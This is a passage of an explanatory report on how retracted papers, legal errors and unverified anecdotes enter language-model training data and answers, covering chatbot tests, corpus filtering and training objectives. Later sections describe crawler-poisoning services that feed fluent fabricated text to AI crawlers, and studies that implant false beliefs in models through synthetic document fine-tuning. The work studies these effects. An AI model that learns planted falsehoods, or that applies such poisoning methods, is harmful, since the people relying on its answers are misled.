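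A retraction means that readers should not rely on a paper, but the paper's claims may still be true. Of the 12,200 matched papers, the notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% and fabricated or falsified data for 7%. Others concern plagiarism (11%) or publishing the same work twice (10%), and a plagiarised result may be correct.

Gracia wrote down the questions, methods and predictions before each step and deposited a timestamped record, though for three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. Six checks on the methods failed, and Gracia reports all of them. The first search rule for EU law got 24 of 30 test cases right, so Gracia changed it, and the new version got 30 of 30 on a fresh sample. The matching of retracted papers also failed its first check, so Gracia measured its precision on 150 new cases, found 145 correct and scaled the total down accordingly.

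A bigger weakness is that one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and classifying, and its work was checked mostly by further sessions of the same model. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the severity ratings but used two other AI systems instead. A law student reviewed the published examples and a handful of other items. The severity ratings deserve more doubt than the counts of exact wording, which should be reasonably reliable.

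### What models answer from memory

Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, each with different answers under the original and corrected texts. The models had no access to documents or search. They gave neither version in 57% of the 295 answers, and only one answer included an admission that the model did not know. Of the 127 answers that gave one of the versions, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. Because there were few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. On one rule about testing plastics that touch food, all five models described a test as optional, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

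These figures don't establish that the models learned the errors from their training data, because a model choosing at random between the two versions would score about the same. Gracia tested the connection more directly with a model trained on a legal corpus that includes EurlexResources. If the model had learned the errors from that corpus, it should have favored the erroneous wording more often than the general model it was built from. Gracia had predicted a difference of at least five percentage points, but the legal model favored the erroneous wording slightly less often, in 53.0% of pairs compared with 54.6% for the general model. The study therefore shows that the errors are in the datasets and that models often produce them, but not that the first causes the second.

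In a second test, Gracia put the original and corrected passages side by side and asked which one applies. The models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia swapped the order, they chose the same version again in only 44 of 236 cases.

Gracia then labelled each passage with its date and with the words "original text" or "corrigendum". The four larger models now chose the corrected version 99 to 100% of the time, while the smallest did so 65% of the time. As Gracia acknowledges, this is an easy test because the label practically gives away the answer. The result is still useful because it shows that the models had been guessing for lack of a little information, which they used once they had it. Gracia put the labels in the prompt, whereas other researchers have tested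 adding source labels during training.

There is some evidence that models have picked up a few retraction notices. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate 217 articles, of which 173 had been retracted and the rest had raised other concerns. (The magazine Horizons incorrectly described all 217 as retracted.) None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction, according to a summary in *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research. According to The Scientist, when the team asked directly whether claims from retracted articles were true, the model judged them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false in 1% of cases.

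A language model that doesn't mention a retraction may still be able to identify it when asked. Thelwall (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* by giving three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles and asking directly about their retraction. The models were all released in 2025 and ran without search. Journals had retracted the articles before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16%, and a version of DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. The rates are probably lower for less widely discussed papers.

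All three models identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas independent guessing would have produced fewer than one such agreement. But the details they gave were usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the notice cites an inaccurate account of the materials and measurements. The models seem to have absorbed news of a few scandals without storing the retraction notices.

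Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 other articles to test whether the models would claim retractions indiscriminately. Working from titles and abstracts, the models falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one 48,803 times. Some of the false claims came with a complete invented notice. In one of these, the model alleged that text and equations had been copied from named journals.

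Even so, a "retracted" label from one of these models is poor evidence, because retractions are rare. If journals had retracted 100 of 100,000 papers, a typical model would, at the rates Thelwall found, correctly label about 15 of them as retracted and wrongly label about 57 others, so nearly four in five of its labels would be false. An answer that a paper has not been retracted gives the user almost no information, since the model would give the same answer for about 85 of the 100 retracted papers.

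### When the chatbot can search

A system with live search could look up the retraction notice. The larger tests of such products date from 2025, and newer versions may well do better. Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, made up of the ten most cited and five recent retractions. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers.

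Three tools marketed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not get a full set of answers right for any paper. Hammer and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on their own static databases, which miss recent changes. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as a failure. But depending on the tool, between two and eight of the 15 papers appeared in topic overviews with no warning, which would be a failure even under looser scoring.

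Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that...?" ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and pointed out the retraction in about 47 of them. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and pointed out the retraction in 32. Naming the retracted paper was the correct answer, so the only fault was failing to mention the retraction. DeepSeek-v3 used just one retracted paper but invented references in 82 answers, which is what one would expect from a model that answers without looking up sources.

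Academic search tools seem to catch well-known retractions more easily. The librarian Aaron Tay tried eight of them on a much-publicised retracted paper about mentorship, and reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that several flagged the retraction, including Ai2 ScholarQA. Yet when MIT Technology Review asked similar tools about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging in June 2025, ScholarQA referred to 17 of the papers and Consensus to 18, all without a warning. A search can find news stories and blog posts about a famous retraction, but the notice may be the only record of an obscure one.

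The problem persisted in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended the retracted Wansink paper as the most relevant study. It also offered the retracted TIGIT paper as the only authoritative citation on its subject. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and McIntosh and Agrawal may have picked them because ChatGPT failed on them. But both papers had been retracted more than two years earlier.

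Asking a chatbot to check a finished reference list is not a reliable way to find retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. The chatbots did not reliably tell the two groups apart, and they gave different answers to the same prompt.

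### Attaching the notice to the copy

In all these cases the correction is a separate document from the paper, often on a public page. Anyone who copies a paper into a repository, a training corpus or a folder of PDFs copies its text as it stood that day, and nothing connects that copy to a notice the journal issues later. A search may also return the paper without the notice, because a question about soy labels matches the wording of a paper about soy labels better than it matches a short notice about duplicated text.

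Models recognise retractions much more often when the notice is on the document itself. Thelwall's set of 34,070 supposedly sound articles included three retracted ones by mistake, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three models recognised these retractions in eight of nine attempts. The same models had missed more than 80% of the famous retractions when the title carried no mark.

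The obvious remedy is to link texts to their retractions and corrections automatically. Publishers give most papers a permanent identifier called a DOI. Crossref, the organisation that registers these identifiers, now distributes the Retraction Watch database. Developers can match a corpus against that list before training and remove or mark the retracted papers. A search tool can check each result before passing it to the model. Gracia proposes the same treatment for law and Internet standards, because the official bodies already publish their corrections in linked or machine-readable form. Consensus has begun to combine retraction data from publishers, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, according to an extract from the MIT Technology Review report posted on beSpacific.

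Matching looks more promising during search than in the training corpus. A journal may retract a paper the week after a model finishes training, but a search tool can check an up-to-date list every time. It also puts the label in the prompt, where the larger models in Gracia's study used it almost perfectly. Matching is fairly reliable when the identifiers are present, and OpenAlex's record of 392 out of 397 suggests that it would miss few retractions in the database. It is harder when a corpus no longer has them. When Gracia matched by title and year, about 3% of matches pointed to another publication of the same work.

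Hammer and colleagues think that research tools should exclude retracted papers by default or flag them clearly, while a general chatbot should usually flag them, because people have legitimate reasons to ask about discredited work. Flagging seems better for training data too. Deleting a paper doesn't remove the articles, press releases and blog posts that repeat its findings, so the model may still learn the claim from those sources, with no record of the retraction.

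The main limit of the remedy is that it misses those secondary copies, because retraction databases list papers rather than claims. A review that relied on a retracted experiment isn't flagged, and a news story about the experiment has no DOI to check. Tay notes that a tool can also miss a retracted paper that a user uploads as a PDF. The tool could look up the title, but only if its developers built it to do so.

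A model cannot make up for a missing notice by judging the text. In Thelwall's follow-up test, Gemma flagged "clear errors" in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, so its output could not be used to pick out the bad ones. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict retractions from an article's title, abstract and details such as the authors' reputations. The model scored 69 out of 100 on a general test set, on a measure that combines how many retractions it caught with how often its warnings were right. This could help an editor decide which submissions to examine first, but Chen and colleagues warn that relying on reputation may treat less established researchers unfairly. For a paper that a journal has already retracted, looking it up is simpler and more accurate.

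Retraction and identifier matching don't work for most unverified anecdotes. The tank story, for example, has no original publisher who could retract it and no identifier to match. A search tool could compare the stories it finds with a collection of known legends, but it would have to recognise them by their content. It would need to match the versions about clouds, shadows and plywood tanks to the same entry.

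## How much self-published and promotional text is in training data, and what filters remove

Developers can check a corpus against a list of retracted papers, but no such list exists for unverified anecdotes like the tank story. Whether one reaches the training data therefore depends on general rules for choosing web pages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) note in *What's In My Big Data?* that companies disclose little about the text used to train systems such as GPT-4, so nearly all the measurements come from corpora that anyone can download.

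### From web page to training text

Most corpora start with a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers build on the crawls that Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, releases roughly every month. A crawler will probably save one copy of a blog post in which an engineer retells the tank story. It may save many copies of a press release about a new camera, because other sites reprint it. If a shop's page for the same camera assembles its text in the visitor's browser, the crawler may store an empty page, as happened with one site that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked up in Common Crawl for *Anti-AI in the Wild*.

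Next, a program extracts the main text and discards menus, page code and, usually, the addresses behind links. When Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by type in *Organize the Web*, they instructed their classifying model to infer where links had been, because it would not see them. Removing links can remove the source of an anecdote, since bloggers often cite by linking. If a blogger links the words "the original paper" to that paper, the corpus usually keeps those words but not the address.

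The next step is rule-based cleaning, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of Google's C4 corpus, describes a typical example. The rules deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They then dropped any page with fewer than five sentences, with placeholder text, or with a word from a list of "bad" words. Together with removing duplicates, this cut the English part of one 2019 crawl from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion.

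The blog post and the press release consist of full sentences, so the filters would keep almost all of their text. The filters would remove the price and the table of specifications from the camera page, and might then discard the page for having fewer than five sentences. If the page stayed in the corpus, it would contain the sales copy without the figures a reader could check.

Rules like these depend on the form of a page. Zhang and colleagues generated meaningless pages in the format of a real site that wastes AI crawlers' time, and ran them through a reproduction of the pipeline behind FineWeb, a large open corpus. The pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages when they had normal punctuation, and 16.4% after the researchers removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

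### Copies and retellings

Web text is full of duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus released in 2023, were copies of others. A common method for finding near-copies splits each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then compares two pages by estimating what fraction of the runs found on either page appear on both, and removes one page if that fraction is high enough.

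Suppose a news site reprints a 500-word press release under a new 20-word introduction. The two pages contain 516 distinct five-word runs between them and share 496, or 96%, so the filter deletes one page. Now suppose two bloggers each paste the same 150-word version of the tank story into a 1,000-word post. The posts share 146 of 1,846 runs, or 8%, so the filter keeps both. Some pipelines also delete passages that recur across pages, which would catch the pasted story. But if the second blogger tells it in new words, with shadows in place of clouds, there is no repeated passage to match.

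Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in Common Crawl's copies of two sites built to trap crawlers. One site reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, so its 179 saved pages contained only 55 distinct texts. The other generated new text for each address, and its 511 saved pages contained 495 distinct texts. Removing duplicates would cut more than two-thirds of the first site's pages but only about 3% of the second's.

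Deduplication based on matching text works much better on press releases than on folklore, because people mostly retell anecdotes in their own words. Twenty versions of the tank story can enter a corpus as twenty documents, even if they all go back to one question at one talk. Developers could compare the meanings of pages instead of their words, which would catch more retellings but might also delete an essay debunking the tank story as another version of it.

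### What remains after cleaning

Wettig and colleagues measured what remains after rule-based cleaning and the removal of duplicates, using a Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens that had been through both steps. They defined 24 formats for web pages, had a large language model label a sample, and trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the whole corpus. The first column of figures below gives the formats' shares of tokens in this corpus. The other two give their shares after each of two popular quality filters selected its highest-scoring pages.

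| Type of page | After cleaning | Selected by FineWeb-Edu | Selected by DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Listicles (articles in the form of a list) | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
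| Individuals' "about" pages | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Total | 45.9% | 27.8% | 34.6% |

Personal blogs were the largest of the 24 formats. The mostly promotional formats (product pages, organisations' news and "about" pages, and spam) together made up 18.8% of the cleaned corpus, about twice the share of news articles (9.0%). Encyclopaedia-style articles made up 3.6%. Comment sections (8.3%) and user reviews (1.9%) are also largely self-published, so the table understates the total for self-published and promotional text.

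These percentages are shares of page formats, and nobody has counted the anecdotes within each format. A university's press release and a supplement maker's are in the same category. In their instructions to the classifying model, Wettig and colleagues warned that an organisation's "about" page may read like an encyclopaedia article but is unverified and may contain self-promotion. Such a page might include a story about two friends founding the company in a garage. The percentages are approximate because the small classifier matched the large model on about 92% of the pages that the large model labelled with high confidence.

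Earlier estimates of how much of C4 comes from blogs differ widely. A 2023 *Washington Post* analysis found that more than half a million personal blogs supplied 3.8% of its tokens, according to Axios' *How we all became AI's brain donors* (2023). Storybench, a site about digital journalism, reports that the *Post* could not classify a third of the sites, often because they had gone offline. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, labelled samples of sites by hand and estimated that blogs supplied 23% of C4, give or take 11 percentage points.

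Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. The *Post* classified whole websites, while Wettig and colleagues classified individual pages, so only they could count a first-person post on a company's or magazine's site as a blog. The share of web text that comes from blogs could therefore be a few per cent or more than a quarter, depending on the definition of a blog.

Any single blog is a tiny part of C4. Willison (2023), a programmer, reported in *19th April 2023* that his widely read blog ranked 106,649th in the dataset, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total. That is a high rank, since the *Post*'s search tool covers 15.7 million sites, according to Goodwin's *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google's C4 dataset*.

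Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT models were trained on BookCorpus, a collection of free ebooks from Smashwords, where authors publish their own work. Bandy and Vincent (2021) audited the dataset in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* and found only 7,185 different books among its 11,038. About a quarter were romances, and 600 were in a vampire category. They describe BookCorpus as "not a significant source of nonfiction". A fully self-published dataset can evidently contain little text presented as fact, so the self-published share of a corpus is a poor proxy for the number of unverified anecdotes in it.

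### What the quality filters score

A quality filter scores each remaining page, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones. FineWeb-Edu's developers used a large language model to rate the educational value of web pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. DCLM-fasttext uses words and pairs of neighbouring words to score how closely a page resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

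Wettig and colleagues had each filter select 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15%. Based on the shares in the table, FineWeb-Edu kept about 11% of the text from personal blogs, 11% from organisations' news and 5% from product pages. DCLM-fasttext kept 17%, 3% and 4%. The camera shop's page would therefore have little chance with either filter, while the press release would have a much better chance with FineWeb-Edu than with DCLM-fasttext. DCLM-fasttext slightly favours blogs, perhaps because explanatory blog posts read a bit like a chatbot's answers.

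Neither score measures truth. The tank story appears in a textbook because it teaches students that a network can learn the wrong lesson from its examples, which is correct whether or not the Army ever ran the experiment. A filter that rewards educational value should therefore give the story a high score. DCLM-fasttext is even less able to detect a false story because it relies on words and word pairs. "The tank pictures were taken on cloudy days" and "the tank pictures were taken on sunny days" contain nearly the same word pairs, and a page with a documented story can have much the same vocabulary as a page with an invented one.

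Developers judge these filters by the benchmark scores of models trained on the filtered text. Wettig and colleagues trained models with about 1.4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and averaged their accuracy on nine tests. The model trained on the cleaned corpus scored 51.6%, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 54.2%.

The score rose to 56.2% when the researchers also controlled the mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text to use. To find a good mixture, they trained 512 very small models on different ones and used the results to predict which would do best on two of the nine tests, one of exam-style questions and one of common-sense sentence completion. They then used FineWeb-Edu to pick the best pages within each category.

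The predicted blend cut product pages from 11.5% to 5.3%, organisations' news from 3.4% to 0.6%, and personal blogs only from 22.9% to 19.7%. Academic writing rose from 2.7% to 16.9% and tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3%. This stage therefore reduces the share of press releases far more than the share of blog anecdotes.

The nine tests cover exam knowledge, elementary science and everyday reasoning. Unlike *TruthfulQA*, none checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so the gains don't show whether the filtered models would repeat more folklore or less. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not capture factual errors. They also note that researchers have come to call data "higher quality" when it improves benchmark scores, although the two tests Wettig's team optimised for favoured very different data mixtures.

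### Nonsense and errors that pass

Zhang and colleagues tested filters on bad text, some of it from Nepenthes, a program that website owners install to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes chooses each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones, so short phrases look normal but the whole text makes no sense. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one Nepenthes page. The page includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

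One page in 443 million is no threat, and the filters removed most of the maze. Zhang and colleagues ran Common Crawl's saved copies of the maze's pages through their reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, and 3.0% survived. The same pipeline kept 8.7% of ordinary crawled pages. Only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English, so it kept roughly three in ten of the English ones, about ten times the rate for the maze's nonsense pages.

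The service Poison Fountain feeds AI crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. Its output resembles anecdotes more closely than nonsense does. Three researchers read 158 of its text documents and found fabricated facts in 42% of them, including a baseball game played by the non-existent Fort Worth Astros. In the reproduced pipelines, 13.0% of the service's text passed FineWeb's filters, 50.8% passed C4's and 0.1% passed those of DCLM-baseline, the corpus that uses DCLM-fasttext.

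Most of the removals behind these low figures came from a rule that doesn't check for mistakes, only that most words on a page contain a letter. The same rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. When Zhang and colleagues ran the quality filters separately, the faulty text scored higher than ordinary web pages. FineWeb-Edu's model gave it an average score of 1.21, against 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. DCLM-baseline's classifier put 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FineWeb-Edu's model scored it higher because most of it is written like technical documentation.

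These rates don't carry over to folk stories, which are not written that way. But the experiment is good evidence that filters don't penalize a fluent page for being wrong. It covers only public pipelines, and commercial developers may have better ones.

Some researchers have instead asked language models to rate the factuality of documents, but a test by Zhang and colleagues gives reason for caution. They asked six models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output, using the same written criteria as the human readers. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Anecdotes would probably be harder to judge. A model can detect that a baseball team doesn't exist, but it may have little basis for judging a story with no first-hand record except whether the story appeared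 in its training data, which would favour the most popular legends.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Website owners can also keep their text out of a corpus, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers that should stay away from the site. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl follows the file. Longpre and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files of the largest sites in three open corpora, including C4. In April 2023, 3% of the news tokens from these sites came from ones that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. A year later, the figure was nearly 45%.

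Smaller sites blocked crawlers much less. In 2024, 3.4% of a random sample of sites fully restricted crawlers, compared with 26.5% of the 2,000 largest. Almost all the sites in the sample were blogs, shops, or the websites of organisations and individuals. Longpre and colleagues infer that crawls which respect the restrictions may shift from news and forums towards organisations' sites and online shops. A camera maker also has less reason to block crawlers than a newspaper that sells its text, because it wants as many people as possible to read its press releases.

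Nobody in this research compared a crawl's contents before and after the restrictions, but a rough calculation suggests the effect is modest. News articles make up 9.0% of the cleaned corpus that Wettig and colleagues measured. If 45% of that text disappeared and everything else stayed, the promotional share would rise from 18.8% to 19.6%. Longpre and colleagues put the share of news sites higher, at up to 23% depending on the corpus. At 23%, the same loss would raise every other category's share by about a tenth.

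The choice of quality filter matters far more. FineWeb-Edu cut the promotional share from 18.8% to 8.6%, and DCLM-fasttext cut it to 5.1%.

The restrictions have also changed since 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite an announcement by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, that more than a million of its customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Many of those customers are probably small businesses and bloggers, so some promotional and self-published text is probably disappearing along with the news. Blocked text can still reach a model through older crawls, which remain available. Goodwin also reports that Reddit planned to charge AI companies for its users' posts, which suggests that some developers will pay for text they can no longer collect for free.

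### The case for keeping self-published text

Dropping blogs and other self-published pages to keep out folklore would also drop some of the writing that corrects it. For the tank story this would make things worse, since the textbook version would stay in the corpus while the essay that investigated it would go. The filter would also remove Mike Sutton's blog paper on the spinach myth and the German prankster's own account of inventing "Wilhelm". People with first-hand knowledge often have no publisher, and a blog may be the only place they write it down.

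Crude filters also remove more of some groups' writing than others'. C4's list of "bad" words was meant to remove offensive pages. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, it removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, only about 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science or law. A ban on self-published text would work differently, but it would probably also most affect the people whom edited publications print least.

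Blogs also seem to be useful training text. When Wettig and colleagues optimised their mixture for exam-style questions alone, the predicted share of personal blogs rose from 22.9% to 26.4%, and for common-sense completion alone it rose to 31.5%. It fell slightly when they optimised for both at once.

The case for keeping promotional text is weaker, since the same mixtures used much less of it. But a press release is a first-hand record of what a company announced and when, and a model trained without it might have to rely on someone else's retelling. The release doesn't establish that the announcement was true. A developer who wants to keep such pages without treating them as neutral reports can leave each page's web address attached to its text during training, which gives the model a clue about who published it.

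## How repeated text becomes a model's belief

Once the tank story has passed the filters, how firmly a model learns it depends on how many documents tell it, how many contradict it and how closely the versions agree.

### What the training objective rewards

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 2.30 when q is 0.1. Pretraining reduces the average loss over the corpus, which is called the cross-entropy.

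Suppose 100 comparable passages mention the tank experiment, and each writer either presents it as real or denies it. Ninety present it as real and ten deny it. If the model always gives the legend probability q and the denial 1 − q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.9, where the loss is 0.33. A model that treats the legend and its denial as equally likely has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives the legend a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.47, because its loss on each denial is 4.6. Giving the legend a probability of only 0.1, as a careful reader of the evidence might, results in a loss of 2.08.

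The same is true for any number of continuations. If continuation k follows a context with frequency pₖ and the model gives it probability qₖ, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

The first part depends only on the text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every qₖ equals pₖ. The best predictions therefore match the text's frequencies.

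The training loss has no term for whether a passage is true or where it came from. A reader who learns that four of five writers copied the fifth should ignore the four copies, but the loss counts all five passages.

The model can do better than a constant prediction of 0.9 if something earlier in a passage signals whether it will repeat or deny the story. Suppose 12 of the 100 passages appear under a heading such as "AI myths". Nine of those 12 deny the story, while only one of the other 88 does. The best prediction for the legend is then 3/12, or 0.25, under such a heading and 87/88, or 0.99, elsewhere. The average prediction is still 0.9, but the loss falls from 0.33 to 0.12. Training therefore pushes the model to learn both the legend and its denial, and where each is likely to appear. This may be why a model can repeat a story when someone wants an example and call it a myth when someone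 asks whether it is true.

Real models only approximate these values. Few passages share exactly the same context, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and developers fine-tune it afterwards. Even at a probability of 0.9, whether the model states a claim without qualification depends on how the system turns probabilities into an answer.

### Rare facts and popular legends

Models recall common facts more reliably than rare ones, though researchers established this on models that are now old. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Kandpal and colleagues, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, among the work linking how often a fact appears in training text to how accurately models answer. Newer models recall far more, but rarity still seems to matter. The three models from 2025 that Thelwall tested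 identified fewer than a fifth of widely discussed retractions from memory.

Repetition usually favours an anecdote over its correction. Many pages tell the tank story, but Edward Fredkin's account of its probable origin comes from one email, so a model could easily learn the story without learning its probable origin. A model may be unable to reproduce an anecdote from its weights if only one or two obscure blogs mention it. Such an anecdote is more likely to reach an answer through live search.

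### When truth has an advantage

If training only matches frequencies, true and false claims that occur equally often should be equally probable to the model. Krestnikov tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, they followed a consistent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) became 6x + 5.

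Checking whether a model gives the correct solution more probability than a wrong one can be a misleading test of whether it prefers the truth. Problems in the random corpus had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model with no preference for truth could match the frequencies by giving 0.5 to the correct solution and about 0.04 to each of the 12 wrong ones, and the correct solution would still be more probable than any single wrong one.

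Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible errors together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

Half the solutions to each problem are correct, so a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. This is the baseline to expect if correct solutions have no advantage over incorrect ones.

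When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Comparing the correct solution with a single error favoured the correct one for 87.4% of problems, which makes the advantage over chance (50%) look about four times as large. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the score was 48.8%, or 49.3% among problems whose two solutions were the same length, so correct solutions had no advantage.

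A plausible reason is that a model can work out a consistent error from the problem but can't predict which random error will appear. Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because one correct rule compresses the data better than many unrelated errors. Two experiments designed to confirm this failed to do so, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as an interpretation.

The evidence for predictability was stronger in a test on models with 418 million to 3.1 billion weights, where the wrong answers followed a pattern. When the models could learn the pattern, the correct answer's share was 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. Krestnikov notes that the lower share might reflect less confidence in the correct arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false pattern.

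When errors agree with one another, models quickly come to favor them as they become more common. In the smallest models, with 3.5 million weights, Krestnikov varied how much of the text followed the false rule. At 60%, the models gave the false solution more probability for 72% of problems, and at 80% they did so for 90%. Random errors have less influence, even when they are common. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's share in the 86-million-weight models was 36%, well above the 20% expected if the models had matched the frequencies in the text.

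All these models are tiny by current standards. On the main corpus, the advantage over random errors did not appear below 86 million weights, partly because the measure gives scores that are too low for very small models. In one unexplained exception, correct solutions scored 55.6% against a consistent false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each calculation.

### A legend told the same way each time

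A polished legend seems more like the consistent rule than the random errors. People who retell it agree on the main point, so it is easy to predict, and nothing in the training objective discourages the model from learning it. But this is an inference from small models trained on mathematics.

Correct algebra works across thousands of problems, so a model that learns it can predict many solutions. The true account of a single event doesn't help a model predict other text in this way, and may lack even the modest advantage that correct algebra has over random errors. Krestnikov ran a test somewhat closer to anecdotes, replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, the models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so the true version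 had no advantage.

Each wrong solution in Krestnikov's corpus also faced a correct one, whereas most unverified anecdotes have no checked account to compete with.

Legends also vary in their details, and a model may learn the main point without the details. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, observed this with real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced some kind of legal action, and only 24 of them were charged over allegedly deliberate fires.

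Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 short passages of this kind, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They ran the training three times and gave each model 12 open prompts about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson. Fifteen of the 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts and one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

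A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases "arrests for arson", the models asserted such arrests in 58% of their responses. Models trained on the inflated number with accurate wording about charges never asserted arrests. The wording clearly mattered more than the number, though the study covers only one family of claims and the effect varied a lot between runs (five, two and eight of 12 answers).

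One way to test whether a model invented an answer is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. The results are harder to interpret here, because the figures varied even though the models had learned the story from text. It makes more sense to check whether the central claim stays the same than whether the numbers do.

### Repeating a claim and believing it

A model belief is a claim that a model states, uses in related tasks and maintains when challenged. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Tian and Rizoiu found that a model can learn to repeat a claim without doing much else with it. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

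The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game. A fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, depending on the model. The rate was low partly because the rule can correct one wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the true city from the false one, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false city only 42.4% of the time.

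Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced much deeper beliefs with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. They did this separately for 24 false claims, grouped by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

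| Class | Example of a false claim | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
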